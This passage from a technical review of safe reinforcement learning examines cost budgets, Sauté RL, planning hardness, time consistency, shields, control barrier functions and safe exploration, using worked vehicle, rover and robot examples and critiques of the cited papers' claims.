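This equivalence is Lemma 1 in the survey by Wachi and colleagues, but the lemma contains a slip in both the preprint and the conference version. The sum on its left side stops at step $h-1$ and so leaves out the current step. If the limit is 1 and two steps cost 1 each, the sum up to the first step is within the limit, but no budget is left for the second. The last line of the survey's proof has the correct form, which sums over the whole episode.

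### Why fixed limits cannot replace a total

Wachi and colleagues conclude from the lemma that a limit on total cost that must hold with certainty can be transformed into their Problem 7, which has a limit for each step. This is false under their definitions, in which a transformation is a change of constraint that leaves exactly the same policies feasible, and the limits in Problem 7 are fixed numbers.

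Suppose there are two steps, the total limit is 1, and each fast step costs 1. Going fast only at step 1 is permitted, so the limit at step 1 must be at least 1. The same reasoning applies to step 2. But these per-step limits then allow the vehicle to go fast at both steps, for a total of 2. Changing the cost function doesn't help. If the state is the same whatever the vehicle did before, any rule applied to each step separately that allows "fast" at step 1 and "fast" at step 2 must allow both together.

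The survey's proof avoids the problem by setting the limit at step $h$ to $b_h$, which varies between episodes. The problem formulation in the earlier MASE paper by Wachi and colleagues allows this, since the agent learns each limit only on reaching the step. Letting the limits depend on history can therefore repair the claim. Alternatively, the designer can add the remaining budget to the state, which makes the constraint $c(s,a) \le b$ stationary.

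The survey also claims that a limit on *expected* total cost can be transformed into limits on the expected cost of each step. It sets the limit at step $h$ to the expected remaining budget, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[b_h]$, which depends on the policy. If the vehicle goes fast at step 1 with probability 0.5, its limit at step 2 is 0.5, but if it always starts slowly, its limit at step 2 is 1. Comparing each step's expected cost with these limits correctly tests any one policy, but a designer cannot write down the limits before knowing the policy. The two-step example also refutes the claim for fixed limits, and letting the limits depend on history does not help, because the expectation averages over all episodes, not just the current one.

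### Spending early and spending evenly

The equivalence fixes how much the vehicle may spend and leaves open when. One option is to spend freely until the budget is gone. Another is to divide what remains equally over the remaining steps, so that the limit at step $h$ is

$$\ell_h = \frac{b_h}{H-h+1}.$$

The table shows both for a vehicle that goes fast whenever its limit allows.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
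|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit, spending freely | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Speed | fast | fast | fast | slow | slow | slow | slow | slow | slow | slow |
| Limit, equal division | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Speed | slow | slow | slow | slow | slow | slow | slow | fast | fast | fast |

Both vehicles collect a total reward of 3 and incur a total cost of 3. Equal division forbids fast driving until the last three steps, because a fast step has a cost of 1 and each step's share of the remaining budget is below 1 until then. Of the 1,024 possible sequences of speeds, 176 keep the total cost within 3, and equal division permits only 8 of them. If the last five steps run past a school, any fast driving in those 8 sequences happens there. If the reward for driving fast falls from 1.0 on the first step to 0.1 on the tenth,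 the vehicle that uses its budget early collects 2.7, while the one that follows equal division collects 0.6.

Equal division makes more sense when costs can be small. If the vehicle could choose a moderate speed with a cost and reward of 0.3 per step, it could hold that speed for the whole trip and still earn 3. Equal division also saves part of the budget for later steps, which is useful if costs late in the episode are hard to avoid.

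Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, builds a shield on this rule. The shield replaces a proposed action if its estimated cost exceeds the current share, and it shrinks the share further in dense or quickly changing traffic. LILAC+, a method for changing environments, also divides its budget equally. Tomashevskiy's formula adds a small constant to the number of remaining steps. In the vehicle's case, this pushes the limit at step 8 just below 1, so the vehicle goes slow there and ends the trip with a reward of 2 instead of 3.

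Tomashevskiy proves that total cost stays within the budget, assuming that the limits over an episode add up to no more than the budget. The limits in the table add up to about 6.3, which is over the budget, because the unused share from each slow step carries over to later steps. The assumption isn't needed, though, because each limit is at most the remaining budget. By the equivalence above, this already guarantees that total cost stays within the budget, provided that the cost estimates are right and some action always meets the limit.

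In four simulated driving tasks, the shield cut the average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%. The only comparison was with the same policy without a shield. A shield with a fixed limit might have done as well, so the experiment doesn't show how much the budget rule contributed.

### Sauté RL

An agent can also learn for itself when to spend. Piunovskiy (2006), in *Dynamic programming in constrained Markov decision processes*, showed that a discounted problem with a limit on total loss that must hold with certainty can be rewritten as an ordinary decision problem and solved by standard methods. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, brought the idea to modern reinforcement learning. The name stands for "safety augmented". The method adds the remaining budget to the state and changes the reward once the budget is overspent:

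$$\tilde{r} = \begin{cases} r(s_h,a_h) & \text{if } b_{h+1} \ge 0,\\ -n & \text{if } b_{h+1} < 0.\end{cases}$$

Here $n$ is a large penalty. No multiplier is needed, and any reinforcement learning algorithm can train on the new reward, because the change is to the environment and leaves the algorithm alone. (The original version checks the budget before the action. That is enough for the endless tasks in the paper's theory, but on a ten-step trip it would miss an overspend at step 10.)

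Sootla and colleagues prove that for any finite penalty $n$, the best policy needs only the state and the remaining budget. As $n$ grows, the best achievable value approaches that of the problem with an infinite penalty, and a policy that solves that problem with a finite value never exceeds the budget. With a finite penalty, the best policy may still risk exceeding it. Suppose the vehicle has used up its budget, and a last manoeuvre would earn a reward of 1 but has a 1% chance of causing a skid that puts the vehicle 1 over budget. With $n = 50$, the manoeuvre's expected reward is $0.99 - 0.50 = 0.49$, so the best policy takes it. The best policy avoids the manoeuvre only when $n$ is above 99.

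In practice, the penalty can be too large. In a double-pendulum balancing task, raising $n$ from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes with unusually high cost, but some reappeared at values of 10,000 and 100,000. Sootla and colleagues attribute this to numerical problems, since ordinary rewards in the task were between 0 and 1 in magnitude.

They trained each method five times and tested the resulting policies on 100 episodes. On a simpler task, swinging up a single pendulum with a budget of 30, three standard algorithms combined with Sauté RL stayed within the budget in every test episode, but their Lagrangian versions and CPO did not. The paper describes the Sauté policies as safe with probability one, which testing can't establish. Even 500 independent episodes without a violation would be consistent with a violation rate of up to about 0.6%, at 95% confidence.

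In the double-pendulum task, CPO and the Lagrangian method met the limit on average, but their costs varied widely because they pursued reward from some starting positions and safety from others. When the experimenters removed the remaining budget from the Sauté agent's observations, the agent became overcautious, left much of the budget unused and did worse at the task. The same change did little harm in the single-pendulum task. Episodes there began from nearly the same position, so the remaining budget at each moment was similar across episodes and the agent hardly needed to observe it.

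Because the budget is the starting value of one state variable, a designer can change it after training. Policies trained with a budget of 60 did about as well with budgets of 40 and 80 as policies trained for those values, except that some episodes exceeded the budget. Training with budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100 improved compliance.

Results were more mixed in Safety Gym, where the robots observe dozens of variables. A few episodes broke the limit, and a few others kept to it but earned very little, which lowered the average reward below that of CPO and the Lagrangian method, both of which regularly broke the limit. Sootla and colleagues did not test several constraints at once, and they acknowledge that the method does not prevent violations during training, since the agent learns about the penalty by incurring it. This is consistent with the method's violations in the later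 comparison with MASE. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) applies the same general approach to endless tasks judged by their average reward.

### How hard it is to plan with a budget

Even when the agent knows the environment perfectly, finding the best way to spend a budget can be hard. Suppose the vehicle has a budget of 4, and going fast on three stretches costs 3, 2 and 2 and earns rewards of 5, 3 and 3. The first stretch offers the most reward per unit of cost, but taking it earns only 5 and leaves 1 unit of budget, which is too little for either of the others. The other two stretches together cost 4 and earn 6. This is the knapsack problem, choosing the most valuable set of items under a weight limit. It is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe that none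 exists.

Adding the remaining budget to the state does not remove the difficulty. In the original example, the vehicle's remaining budget can only be 3, 2, 1 or 0 before it overspends. But if every stretch had its own finely graded cost, each combination of fast stretches could leave a different remainder, giving as many as 1,024 remainders after ten steps and about $10^{15}$ after fifty.

*Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Mc Mahan, ICML 2025) sets out which cases are computationally hard. Finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard with a single constraint. With two or more, even finding a deterministic policy that meets them is NP-hard. If the policy can randomise, linear programming efficiently solves problems with limits on expected cost, but problems with limits on the probability of a violation or limits that must hold with certainty remain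 hard.

The paper's main result is an algorithm that nevertheless finds good approximations in polynomial time. It rounds costs up to multiples of a small unit as it plans, which leaves far fewer values to consider. For problems with finitely many states and a fixed number of constraints, it returns a policy that earns at least as much reward as the best permitted one and exceeds each limit by at most a chosen $\epsilon$. A designer who cannot accept any excess can run it with a limit of $d - \epsilon$, but the policy is then only guaranteed to earn at least as much as the best one permitted under that stricter limit. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the vehicle's budget would drop from 3 to 2.9, enough for only two fast steps, so the guaranteed reward would fall from 3 to 2.

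### When a plan looks wrong midway

If a limit must hold with certainty, the best plan for a vehicle halfway through its trip depends only on its state and remaining budget. The rest of its original best plan is still the best way to use that budget, whatever happened earlier. This is a version of Bellman's principle of optimality, on which most reinforcement learning relies. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (Haviv, 1996) gives an example in which a limit on expected cost violates the principle.

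*On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) gives a numerical example. A process runs forever, and the expected share of time it spends in bad states must not exceed 0.125. At the start, the process enters one of two situations with equal probability. In the first, it earns nothing and spends 0.2 of its time in bad states, whatever the agent does. In the second, the agent chooses between a cautious option that earns 10 per step and a bold option that earns 20 per step but puts the process in bad states 0.1 of the time.

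From the start, the bold option is not allowed, because the expected share would be $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.15$. So the agent plans to be cautious. But if chance brings it to the point where it must choose, the bold option would now keep the share at 0.1, below the limit of 0.125, and double the reward, so the plan that was best at the start looks needlessly cautious.

The apparent contradiction arises from applying the original limit again at the halfway point. An expected limit has to be shared among the possible futures. Mc Mahan writes this as a condition on the budgets $b_{s'}$ that the agent assigns to the next states:

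$$c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, b_{s'} \;\le\; b.$$

In Haviv's example, which concerns long-run averages, the first outcome uses 0.2, so the other can use at most 0.05, since $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.125$. Chong and colleagues prove that the original plan remains optimal under this reduced limit. Chow and Pavone (2015), in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, similarly include a limit on future risk in the state. The cost incurred so far is not enough to determine such a limit. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) also points out that how much more cost the agent may incur depends on the costs of branches it did not take.

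Whether the cautious choice is reasonable depends on why the designer wanted an average. If 1,000 machines each face Haviv's problem, and all those that reach the choice are bold, the average share of bad time across the fleet is 0.15, which breaks the limit. Someone responsible for the fleet's total emissions should therefore want the machines to keep to the plan. It is much harder to justify restricting a single patient's treatment because of something that might have happened to them but didn't.

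Haviv proposed requiring the limit to hold in every run. This restores Bellman's principle, but no policy in his example can meet the requirement, because half of all runs spend 0.2 of their time in bad states under any policy. Chong and colleagues suggest limiting only the outcomes that the agent's decision can affect. The agent may then be bold, but the designer has to accept an overall average of 0.15.

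A limit on an expected value can also become too lax partway through. In another example from Chong and colleagues, a person wants the expected share of time spent broke to be at most 0.3. The person has a 1% chance of winning the lottery, and without a win, living prudently leads to a share of 0.2. The slack of 0.1 in the 99% of cases without a win raises the limit after a win to $0.3 + 0.1 \times 99 = 10.2$. Since a share of time cannot exceed 1, there is effectively no limit after a win, and the best plan is to squander the winnings.

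Limits on other statistics, such as variance, can even make it optimal to incur extra cost deliberately. Chow and Pavone describe a problem in which total cost is either 10 or 20 with equal probability, so its variance is 25. If the limit on variance is below 25, the best policy adds another 10 when the cost would have been 10, so that the total is always 20 and the variance is zero.

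## Blocking unsafe actions when the safe set is fixed and when it moves

A multiplier controls only average cost, so it cannot rule out a rare crash. If even one crash is unacceptable, the designer can add a shield, which replaces dangerous actions before the agent takes them. The shield must check more than the next state, because a crash may become unavoidable several steps before it happens.

### States from which safety can last

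Suppose a vehicle approaches a wall. Its state is the number of free cells ahead and its speed in cells per step. At each step it can raise its speed by one, hold it or lower it by one, and it then moves at the new speed. With two free cells and a speed of 3, the vehicle has not hit anything, so its state meets the constraint. But no choice of actions can keep it safe, because even if it brakes as hard as it can, it moves two cells at the first step and hits the wall at the second.

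To find the states from which safety can last, start with all the states that meet the constraint and repeatedly remove those with no way to remain:

$$
V_0 = S_{\text{safe}}, \qquad V_{k+1} = \{\, s \in V_k : \text{some action leads only to states in } V_k \,\}.
$$

From a state in $V_k$, the agent can stay safe for $k$ more steps, whatever the random outcomes. The sets never grow as $k$ increases, so in a task with finitely many states they eventually stop changing. Every state in the final set $V$ has an action that leads only to states in $V$, so an agent that starts in $V$ can stay there forever. Control engineers call $V$ a controlled invariant set. For the vehicle, braking from speed $v$ takes $(v-1) + (v-2) + \dots + 1 = v(v-1)/2$ cells, so $V$ contains the states with at least that many free cells.

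A shield allows an action only if all the states it could lead to are in $V$. Suppose the vehicle has six free cells and a speed of 3. Speeding up to 4 would leave it with two free cells, but that speed needs six, so the shield blocks the action. Holding its speed would leave three free cells, which is exactly enough for speed 3, so the shield allows it. Like LSVI-NEW, the shield needs the possible next states but not their probabilities. If the rules depend on the stage of a task, the same calculation works on pairs of location and stage.

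When the safe set moves on a known schedule, each step needs its own set. Write $S_h$ for the states that are safe at step $h$. As in LSVI-NEW, the calculation works backwards from the last step, where $V_H = S_H$:

$$
V_h = \{\, s \in S_h : \text{some action leads only to states in } V_{h+1} \,\}.
$$

Suppose a robot is in an alcove whose only exit is a passage to the open floor. A crane will block the passage from step 6 and sweep over the alcove from step 8. If the robot is in the alcove at step 4, it can still leave, reaching the passage at step 5 and the open floor at step 6. If it is still in the alcove at step 5, it is trapped, even though the alcove remains safe for two more steps. The alcove is therefore in $S_5$ but not in $V_5$. An agent that can stand still in a safe place can stay safe forever by doing so if the safe set is fixed, but standing still may not be enough if the set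 moves.

### How far ahead a shield must look

In many tasks every action carries some risk, so a shield that allowed only actions certain to be safe would block everything. A probabilistic shield allows a small risk over a limited number of steps. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) allows an action if the agent could then stay safe for $n$ steps with probability at least $1-\theta$. By default, $\theta$ is 5% and $n$ is 100.

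This test does not limit the risk of a whole episode to 5%, because it ignores the risks the agent has already taken. The shield would allow an agent to take 20 separate gambles, each with a 5% chance of disaster and no danger afterwards. The chance of at least one disaster would then be about 64%.

The lookahead also matters a great deal. Brorholt and colleagues tested several values on small simulated tasks, training the agent 100 times for each value. In the crossroads task, the agent starts by choosing between a safe road and a risky but higher-reward one, then follows it for 100 steps. In the gravity task, the agent earns reward at checkpoints near a gravity well that can drag it in. The table shows the final policy's mean reward and its probability of producing an unsafe episode.

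| Lookahead (steps) | Crossroads | Gravity |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 / 40.1% | 24.61 / 47.1% |
| 50 | 9.57 / 40.1% | 19.36 / 13.2% |
| 75 | 9.57 / 40.1% | 13.55 / 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 / 0.0% | 8.27 / 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 / 0.0% | 1.24 / 1.5% |

At the crossroads, a lookahead of 75 steps was no better than one of 6, because neither revealed the danger while the agent could still choose the other road. In the gravity task, longer lookahead made the policy steadily safer, but the agent lost almost all the reward. Without a shield, 99.2% of the agent's episodes in that task were unsafe, despite a penalty for violations.

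The shield in these experiments changed during training, although the environment did not. The shield was initially given the possible transitions but not their probabilities. Brorholt and colleagues estimated the probabilities as ranges from the agent's experience and recomputed the shield every 1,000 episodes. If the estimated risk of an action is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses the lower figure and allows it. A robust shield can prevent the agent from learning that an action is safe, because the agent can't gather data on an action while it is blocked.

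Brorholt and colleagues let the agent choose at random from all actions, including blocked ones, 5% of the time. This helps it learn but leaves about five unshielded choices in a 100-step training episode. Changing the shield also disturbs the policy. Reward dropped after the first update in three of the five tasks because the agent had learned to act under a different set of permitted actions.

### Barrier functions

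Listing states is impractical for a robot whose position and speed vary continuously. Engineers instead describe the safe set with a function $B$ of the state $x$ that is positive inside the set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. Suppose the state changes at the rate $f(x) + g(x)u$, where $u$ is the control input, such as a motor command. Then $B$ is a control barrier function if, at every state in the safe set, some available $u$ satisfies

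$$
\nabla B(x)^\top \bigl(f(x) + g(x)u\bigr) \;\ge\; -k\,B(x).
$$

The left side is the rate at which $B$ changes, and $k$ is a positive constant. More general versions replace $kB$ with any increasing function of $B$ that is zero when $B$ is zero. $B$ can fall quickly deep inside the safe set but cannot fall at all on the boundary. This keeps the system safe because the condition makes $e^{kt}B$ non-decreasing over time, so $B$ at time $t$ is at least $e^{-kt}$ times its starting value. If $B$ starts at zero or above, it stays there. Wachi and colleagues note in their survey that barrier functions fit their formulation of a fixed per-step limit that must hold with certainty, with $-B$ as the cost and 0 as the limit.

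A barrier filter replaces the policy's proposed input with the closest one that satisfies the condition. Finding that input is a quadratic programme, which computers solve quickly. Suppose a vehicle directly controls its speed $u$ and must stay at least 5 metres from an obstacle. Let $B$ be the gap minus 5, and let $k$ be 0.5 per second. The gap shrinks at rate $u$, so the condition is $u \le 0.5\,(\text{gap} - 5)$. At a gap of 25 metres, the filter allows up to 10 metres per second. At 15 metres it allows up to 5, and at 5 metres the vehicle must stop.

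This $B$ fails for a real car, which controls its acceleration, not its speed. The rate at which the gap changes depends on the present speed, which the car cannot change instantly. *Exact-Time Safety Recovery using Time-Varying Control Barrier Functions with Optimal Barrier Tracking* (2026) defines a function's relative degree as the number of times one must differentiate it before the control input appears, so the gap has a relative degree of 2. One remedy is to subtract the braking distance from the gap, which gives $B = \text{gap} - v^2/(2b)$, where $v$ is the speed and $b$ is the strongest braking. Under full braking, the gap and the braking distance shrink at the same rate, so $B$ stays constant and the condition holds. As with the wall, a valid $B$ must exclude states that are safe now but cannot stay safe.

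If the safe set moves, $B$ depends on time as well as on the state. Its rate of change then has an extra term:

$$
\frac{\partial B}{\partial t}(x,t) + \nabla_x B(x,t)^\top \bigl(f(x) + g(x)u\bigr) \;\ge\; -k\,B(x,t).
$$

The new term is the rate at which $B$ would change if the vehicle stood still. If the obstacle moves towards the vehicle at 2 metres per second, the term is $-2$ and the condition becomes $u \le 0.5\,(\text{gap} - 5) - 2$. At a gap of 25 metres, the filter allows 8 metres per second instead of 10. At 9 metres the vehicle must stop, and at 5 metres it must reverse at 2 metres per second. Without the new term, the filter would make the vehicle stop at 5 metres but not reverse, so the obstacle would breach the margin.

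*AegisFlow* (2026) notes that one can also handle a moving set by adding time as an extra state. The result is the same because the extra state increases at a rate of 1, so it adds exactly the new term to the rate of change of $B$. *Robust Adaptive Time-Varying Control Barrier Function with Application to Robotic Surface Treatment* (2025) and *Reactive Robot-Centric Safety for Autonomous Navigation in Constrained and Dynamic Environments* (2026) both use time-dependent barriers.

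A robot usually has to work out $B$ from its sensors, and its latest scan of a moving obstacle is already out of date. *Distance-Certified Safe Control in Unknown Environments via Spatio-Temporal Composition of Gaussian Processes* (Zarabini, Di Gregorio and Notarstefano, 2026) allows for this by enlarging the safety margin. If the obstacle's boundary moves at no more than a known speed $\bar v$, and the robot relies on a scan for at most $\tau$ seconds, the scan must certify a distance of $d + \bar v \tau$ to guarantee a distance of $d$. For example, if the required distance is 0.5 metres, the maximum speed is 1 metre per second and scans expire after 0.5 seconds, the scan must certify 1 metre. The method adds a further margin for gaps between the points of the scan. It also fades each scan in and out, since a sudden switch between barriers would leave the time derivative undefined.

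Zarabini and colleagues prove that the robot then keeps its distance, assuming the quadratic programme always has a solution. In the example with the approaching obstacle, this assumption fails for a vehicle that cannot reverse, because no input is permitted once the gap falls below 9 metres.

### Exploring a fixed but unknown safe set

Shields and barriers both require knowledge of which states are unsafe. A rover on unfamiliar ground has to learn this without driving down a slope it cannot climb back up. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) proposes an algorithm for this called SafeMDP. The agent knows where each action leads and must stay in states whose safety value $y(s)$ is at least $y_{\min}$. It does not know these values in advance, but it can take noisy measurements of them in the states it visits.

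To predict the rest, the agent uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes similar states have similar values. For every state it gives an estimate and a margin of error, which is small near measured states and large far from them. Let $\underline{y}(s)$ be the lower end of the resulting range. Suppose also that the true value changes by no more than $L$ per unit of distance. The agent may then add a state $s$ to its safe set if it passes three tests:

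- some state $s'$ already in the set satisfies $\underline{y}(s') - L\,d(s,s') \ge y_{\min}$, where $d(s,s')$ is the distance between the two states
- the agent can reach $s$ in one step from the set
- from $s$ there is a path back to the set through states that pass the first test.

The return path may take many steps, but the agent can rely on it because safe states stay safe, so the certified set never shrinks. The agent travels to the state it is least certain about, among those that could help enlarge the set, and takes a measurement there. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent never visits an unsafe state and eventually explores everything it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy. The agent must begin with a set of states it knows are safe and can move between, though a single state is enough if the agent can stay there.

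In a test on a digital model of a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, the simulated rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but SafeMDP used a stricter limit of 25. One corner of the map had a hill too steep to climb, and another had a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. In 525 iterations, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach, without attempting an unsafe action. A version without the return test soon reached a place with no safe path onwards. A version that ignored the slope limit crossed the edge of the crater and attempted an unsafe action, as did random exploration.

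The theorem does not cover this run, because Turchetta and colleagues used narrower error margins than it requires. Their margins were $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4, standard deviations on either side of the estimate. If the model is right, the true value falls below this range about 8% of the time. The stricter slope limit provided some protection against these errors.

### Exploring when the safe set can shrink

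Near the Moon's south pole, the Sun stays close to the horizon and casts long shadows that move across the ground, so a place that was safe for a solar-powered rover may be dark when the rover returns. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety* (Wachi, Kajino and Munawar, 2018) adapts SafeMDP to such cases. Its algorithm, ST-SafeMDP, lets the safety value depend on time as well as state, and uses a Gaussian process that gives old measurements less weight. The algorithm also assumes that the safety value changes by at most $L_s$ per unit of distance and $L_t$ per time step.

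Suppose the rover measures a safety value of 0.8 in its cell, the required value is 0.5, and the worst-case losses are 0.1 per cell and 0.05 per step. Ignoring measurement noise, this one measurement certifies a cell $D$ cells away after $n$ steps if

$$
0.8 - 0.1D - 0.05n \ge 0.5.
$$

| Steps since the measurement | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified distance (cells) | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none |

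When the rover takes the measurement, it can use it to certify cells up to three away as safe. After four steps, it can certify cells only up to one away. At steps 5 and 6 it can certify only the cell where it took the measurement, and at step 7 it can certify none. If safety never changed, the range would stay at three cells. In a changing environment, the rover has to keep measuring just to keep the cells it has already certified.

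The return test also has to change, because a place that was safe at time $t-1$ may no longer be safe when the rover gets back to it. The rover must instead be able to move to a place that will be safe at time $t+1$. Let $\hat S_t$ be the set of states the agent may visit at time $t$. Each state in it must pass the safety test for time $t$, be one step from $\hat S_{t-1}$, and have an action that leads into $\hat S_{t+1}$. This definition is circular because $\hat S_t$ depends on $\hat S_{t+1}$, which consists of states one step from $\hat S_t$ and also depends on $\hat S_{t+2}$. If the agent knew the future safety values, it could work backwards from the last step, as it can with the crane, but here it has to learn them.

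Wachi and colleagues break the circle by replacing $\hat S_{t+1}$ with a set that the agent can compute from what it already knows:

$$
G = \{\, s : \underline{y}(t-1,s') - L_s\,d(s,s') - 2L_t \ge y_{\min} \text{ for some } s' \in \hat S_{t-1} \,\}.
$$

This set contains the states that will still be safe at $t+1$ even if safety falls as fast as possible for two steps. If the measurement of 0.8 was taken at time $t-1$, the value could fall to 0.7 by $t+1$, so $G$ contains the cells within two cells of the measured one. The rover may enter a cell at time $t$ only if it can then be in $G$ at $t+1$, either by moving or by staying put.

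This replacement is conservative because it leaves out states that will be safe but that the agent cannot yet certify. It is also too permissive, because a state in $G$ is safe at $t+1$, but the agent does not check whether it can go anywhere safe from there at $t+2$. If a shadow covered the alcove and its passage at the times the crane does, the rule could accept the alcove at step 5 because the rover can wait there at step 6, even though by then it has no way out. Wachi and colleagues claim only to reduce the chance of getting stuck. They prove that each state the agent picks from the certified set is safe with high probability, but not that there will always be a state to pick.

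SafeMDP picks a distant target and travels there without measuring on the way, whereas ST-SafeMDP chooses only the next cell, because safety can change during a longer trip. Where possible, ST-SafeMDP picks a cell whose measurement might enlarge the safe set. Among those cells, it favours a high predicted value, because such a cell is likely to stay safe for longer, and high uncertainty, because a measurement there is more informative.

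In the first simulation, Wachi and colleagues generated 100 random grids of 20 by 20 cells with changing safety values. In the second, they divided a square kilometre of real terrain near the lunar south pole into 10-metre cells and used each cell's brightness as its safety value. They interpolated between five images of the area to create 200 time steps over about 15 days.

The experiments compared ST-SafeMDP with four alternatives. One ignored time, and another modelled changes over time as the same everywhere. The last two ignored safety, with one moving at random and the other going wherever it could learn most. Precision is the share of cells certified as safe that were safe, and recall is the share of safe cells that the method certified.

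| Method | Failures in 100 grids | Precision / recall, grids | Unsafe actions, Moon | Precision / recall, Moon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-SafeMDP | 0 | 1.00 / 0.43 | 0 | 1.00 / 0.24 |
| Same change everywhere | 25 | 0.85 / 0.36 | 14 | 0.82 / 0.22 |
| Ignores time | 36 | 0.78 / 0.28 | 17 | 0.72 / 0.21 |
| Seeks information only | 100 | – | 55 | – |
| Random | 100 | – | 47 | – |

Ignoring time made exploration more dangerous and also reduced coverage, as measured by recall. But ST-SafeMDP certified only about a quarter of the safe lunar cells.

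The evidence for the algorithm's safety is encouraging but limited. Zero failures in 100 grids is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence, and the lunar result comes from a single map. Interpolating between five images also makes the light change smoothly, as the algorithm assumes, whereas the edge of a real shadow can cross a cell much faster. Wachi and colleagues explicitly exclude hazards that appear suddenly between steps. Like Turchetta and colleagues, they used a margin of 1.4 standard deviations instead of the margin their theorem requires.

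### Safe decisions without a changing state

Some problems change over time but have no state through which past decisions limit later ones. An operator who divides the flow of gas among several compressors can choose any division today, whatever yesterday's was. Such problems require no reachability or return test, only a prediction of which decisions are safe now. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (Li, Zagorowska and colleagues, 2024) proposes TVSafeOpt for these problems, extending an earlier algorithm, SafeOpt, which assumes that safety does not change.

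TVSafeOpt keeps a range for the safety value of every possible decision. At each step it widens the range by the most the value could have changed, then narrows it using the latest data. Suppose the range was 0.30 to 0.60, the value can change by 0.05 per step, and the latest data alone put it between 0.20 and 0.50. The old range widens to 0.25 to 0.65, and its overlap with the data gives a new range of 0.25 to 0.50. The algorithm certifies a decision as safe based on the lower end of its range, after also allowing for the next change. The set of certified decisions can therefore shrink, and the algorithm stops if the set becomes empty.

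Li and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every certified decision is safe. Their proof that the algorithm finds nearly the best decision applies only to periods when the problem has stopped changing. Because the maximum rates of change are hard to estimate in practice, they also give a version that relies on the Gaussian process alone, but the safety proof does not cover it.

In a case study comparing TVSafeOpt with SafeOpt, three simulated compressors had to meet a changing demand for gas with as little power as possible, while wear gradually reduced their efficiency. TVSafeOpt's certified sets contained 73.9% fewer unsafe decisions than SafeOpt's, including decisions that were never used. They also covered 40.0% less of the truly safe region, and the total reward lost compared with the best safe decisions was 74.9% higher. Some unsafe decisions remained in TVSafeOpt's sets,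 so its certificates were not fully reliable in this test.

On a smaller artificial problem, TVSafeOpt did better than SafeOpt on both safety and performance. Its certified sets stayed within the truly safe region at the three times shown, and its total loss was 77.3% lower. Allowing for change therefore does not always worsen performance. Li and colleagues attribute the worse performance in the compressor study to large changes in the reward from one step to the next and to the smaller certified sets.

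### When no safe action remains

A set of permitted actions can become empty because no safe action exists or because the agent cannot certify one. The vehicle that cannot reverse from an approaching obstacle has no safe action. The rover whose last measurement is seven steps old may have one, since its cell may still have a value of 0.8, but it cannot certify it. A new measurement would help the rover but not the vehicle. An algorithm cannot distinguish the two cases from the empty set alone.

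When no action passes the safety test, TVSafeOpt stops and MASE uses its emergency stop. These responses are only as safe as the stop itself. Many shields instead relax their test. If no action reaches the required 95% chance of safety, the shield of Brorholt and colleagues allows every action within 1 percentage point of the safest. With estimated chances of 90.0%, 89.3% and 80.0%, it would allow the first two, and the policy could take the second if it had a higher expected reward.

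In the aircraft task, where the agent must avoid another plane that changes altitude at random, the shield used this fallback most of the time. The final policies were unsafe in about 8% of episodes, above the 5% threshold, at every lookahead from 6 to 200 steps. The fallback also relies on the same estimates the shield used when it found no safe action. Early in training, the robust shield rated every action as unsafe, so the "safest" action could just be the one with the most data.

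*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar fallback for robots whose mass, friction and other physical properties vary between episodes. The shield estimates the current dynamics from recent movements. When the robot is near a hazard, the shield samples several actions from the policy, predicts where each would lead, and scores its safety after subtracting a margin based on recent prediction errors. It then picks from the safest actions that still count as safe, or takes the highest-scoring action if none do.

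Kwon and colleagues prove that the long-run share of unsafe steps is at most

$$
\delta + \bar\epsilon\,(1-\delta),
$$

where $\delta$ is the chance that a prediction misses by more than its margin. The term $\bar\epsilon$ allows for steps at which no safe action is available. With $\delta = 2\%$, the bound is 2% if a safe action always exists. If $\bar\epsilon$ is 10%, it rises to 11.8%, and nothing in the theorem prevents $\bar\epsilon$ from being 1, when the bound says nothing at all. In simulation, adding the shield and a safety term in training gave lower violation rates than six existing methods, at similar levels of reward. The full check ran on between 7% and 29% of steps, depending on the task. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further and drives its shield with forecasts of change.

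In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), the shield tightens its estimates of unknown physical parameters as data come in, and each update uses part of a fixed safety budget. Once the budget is used up, the shield keeps working, but its estimates stop changing and it can no longer become less cautious. If each training episode has a new budget, the bound on risk over all of training is the budget multiplied by the number of episodes. With a 0.1% risk per episode, the bound reaches 100% after 1,000 episodes and no longer guarantees anything.

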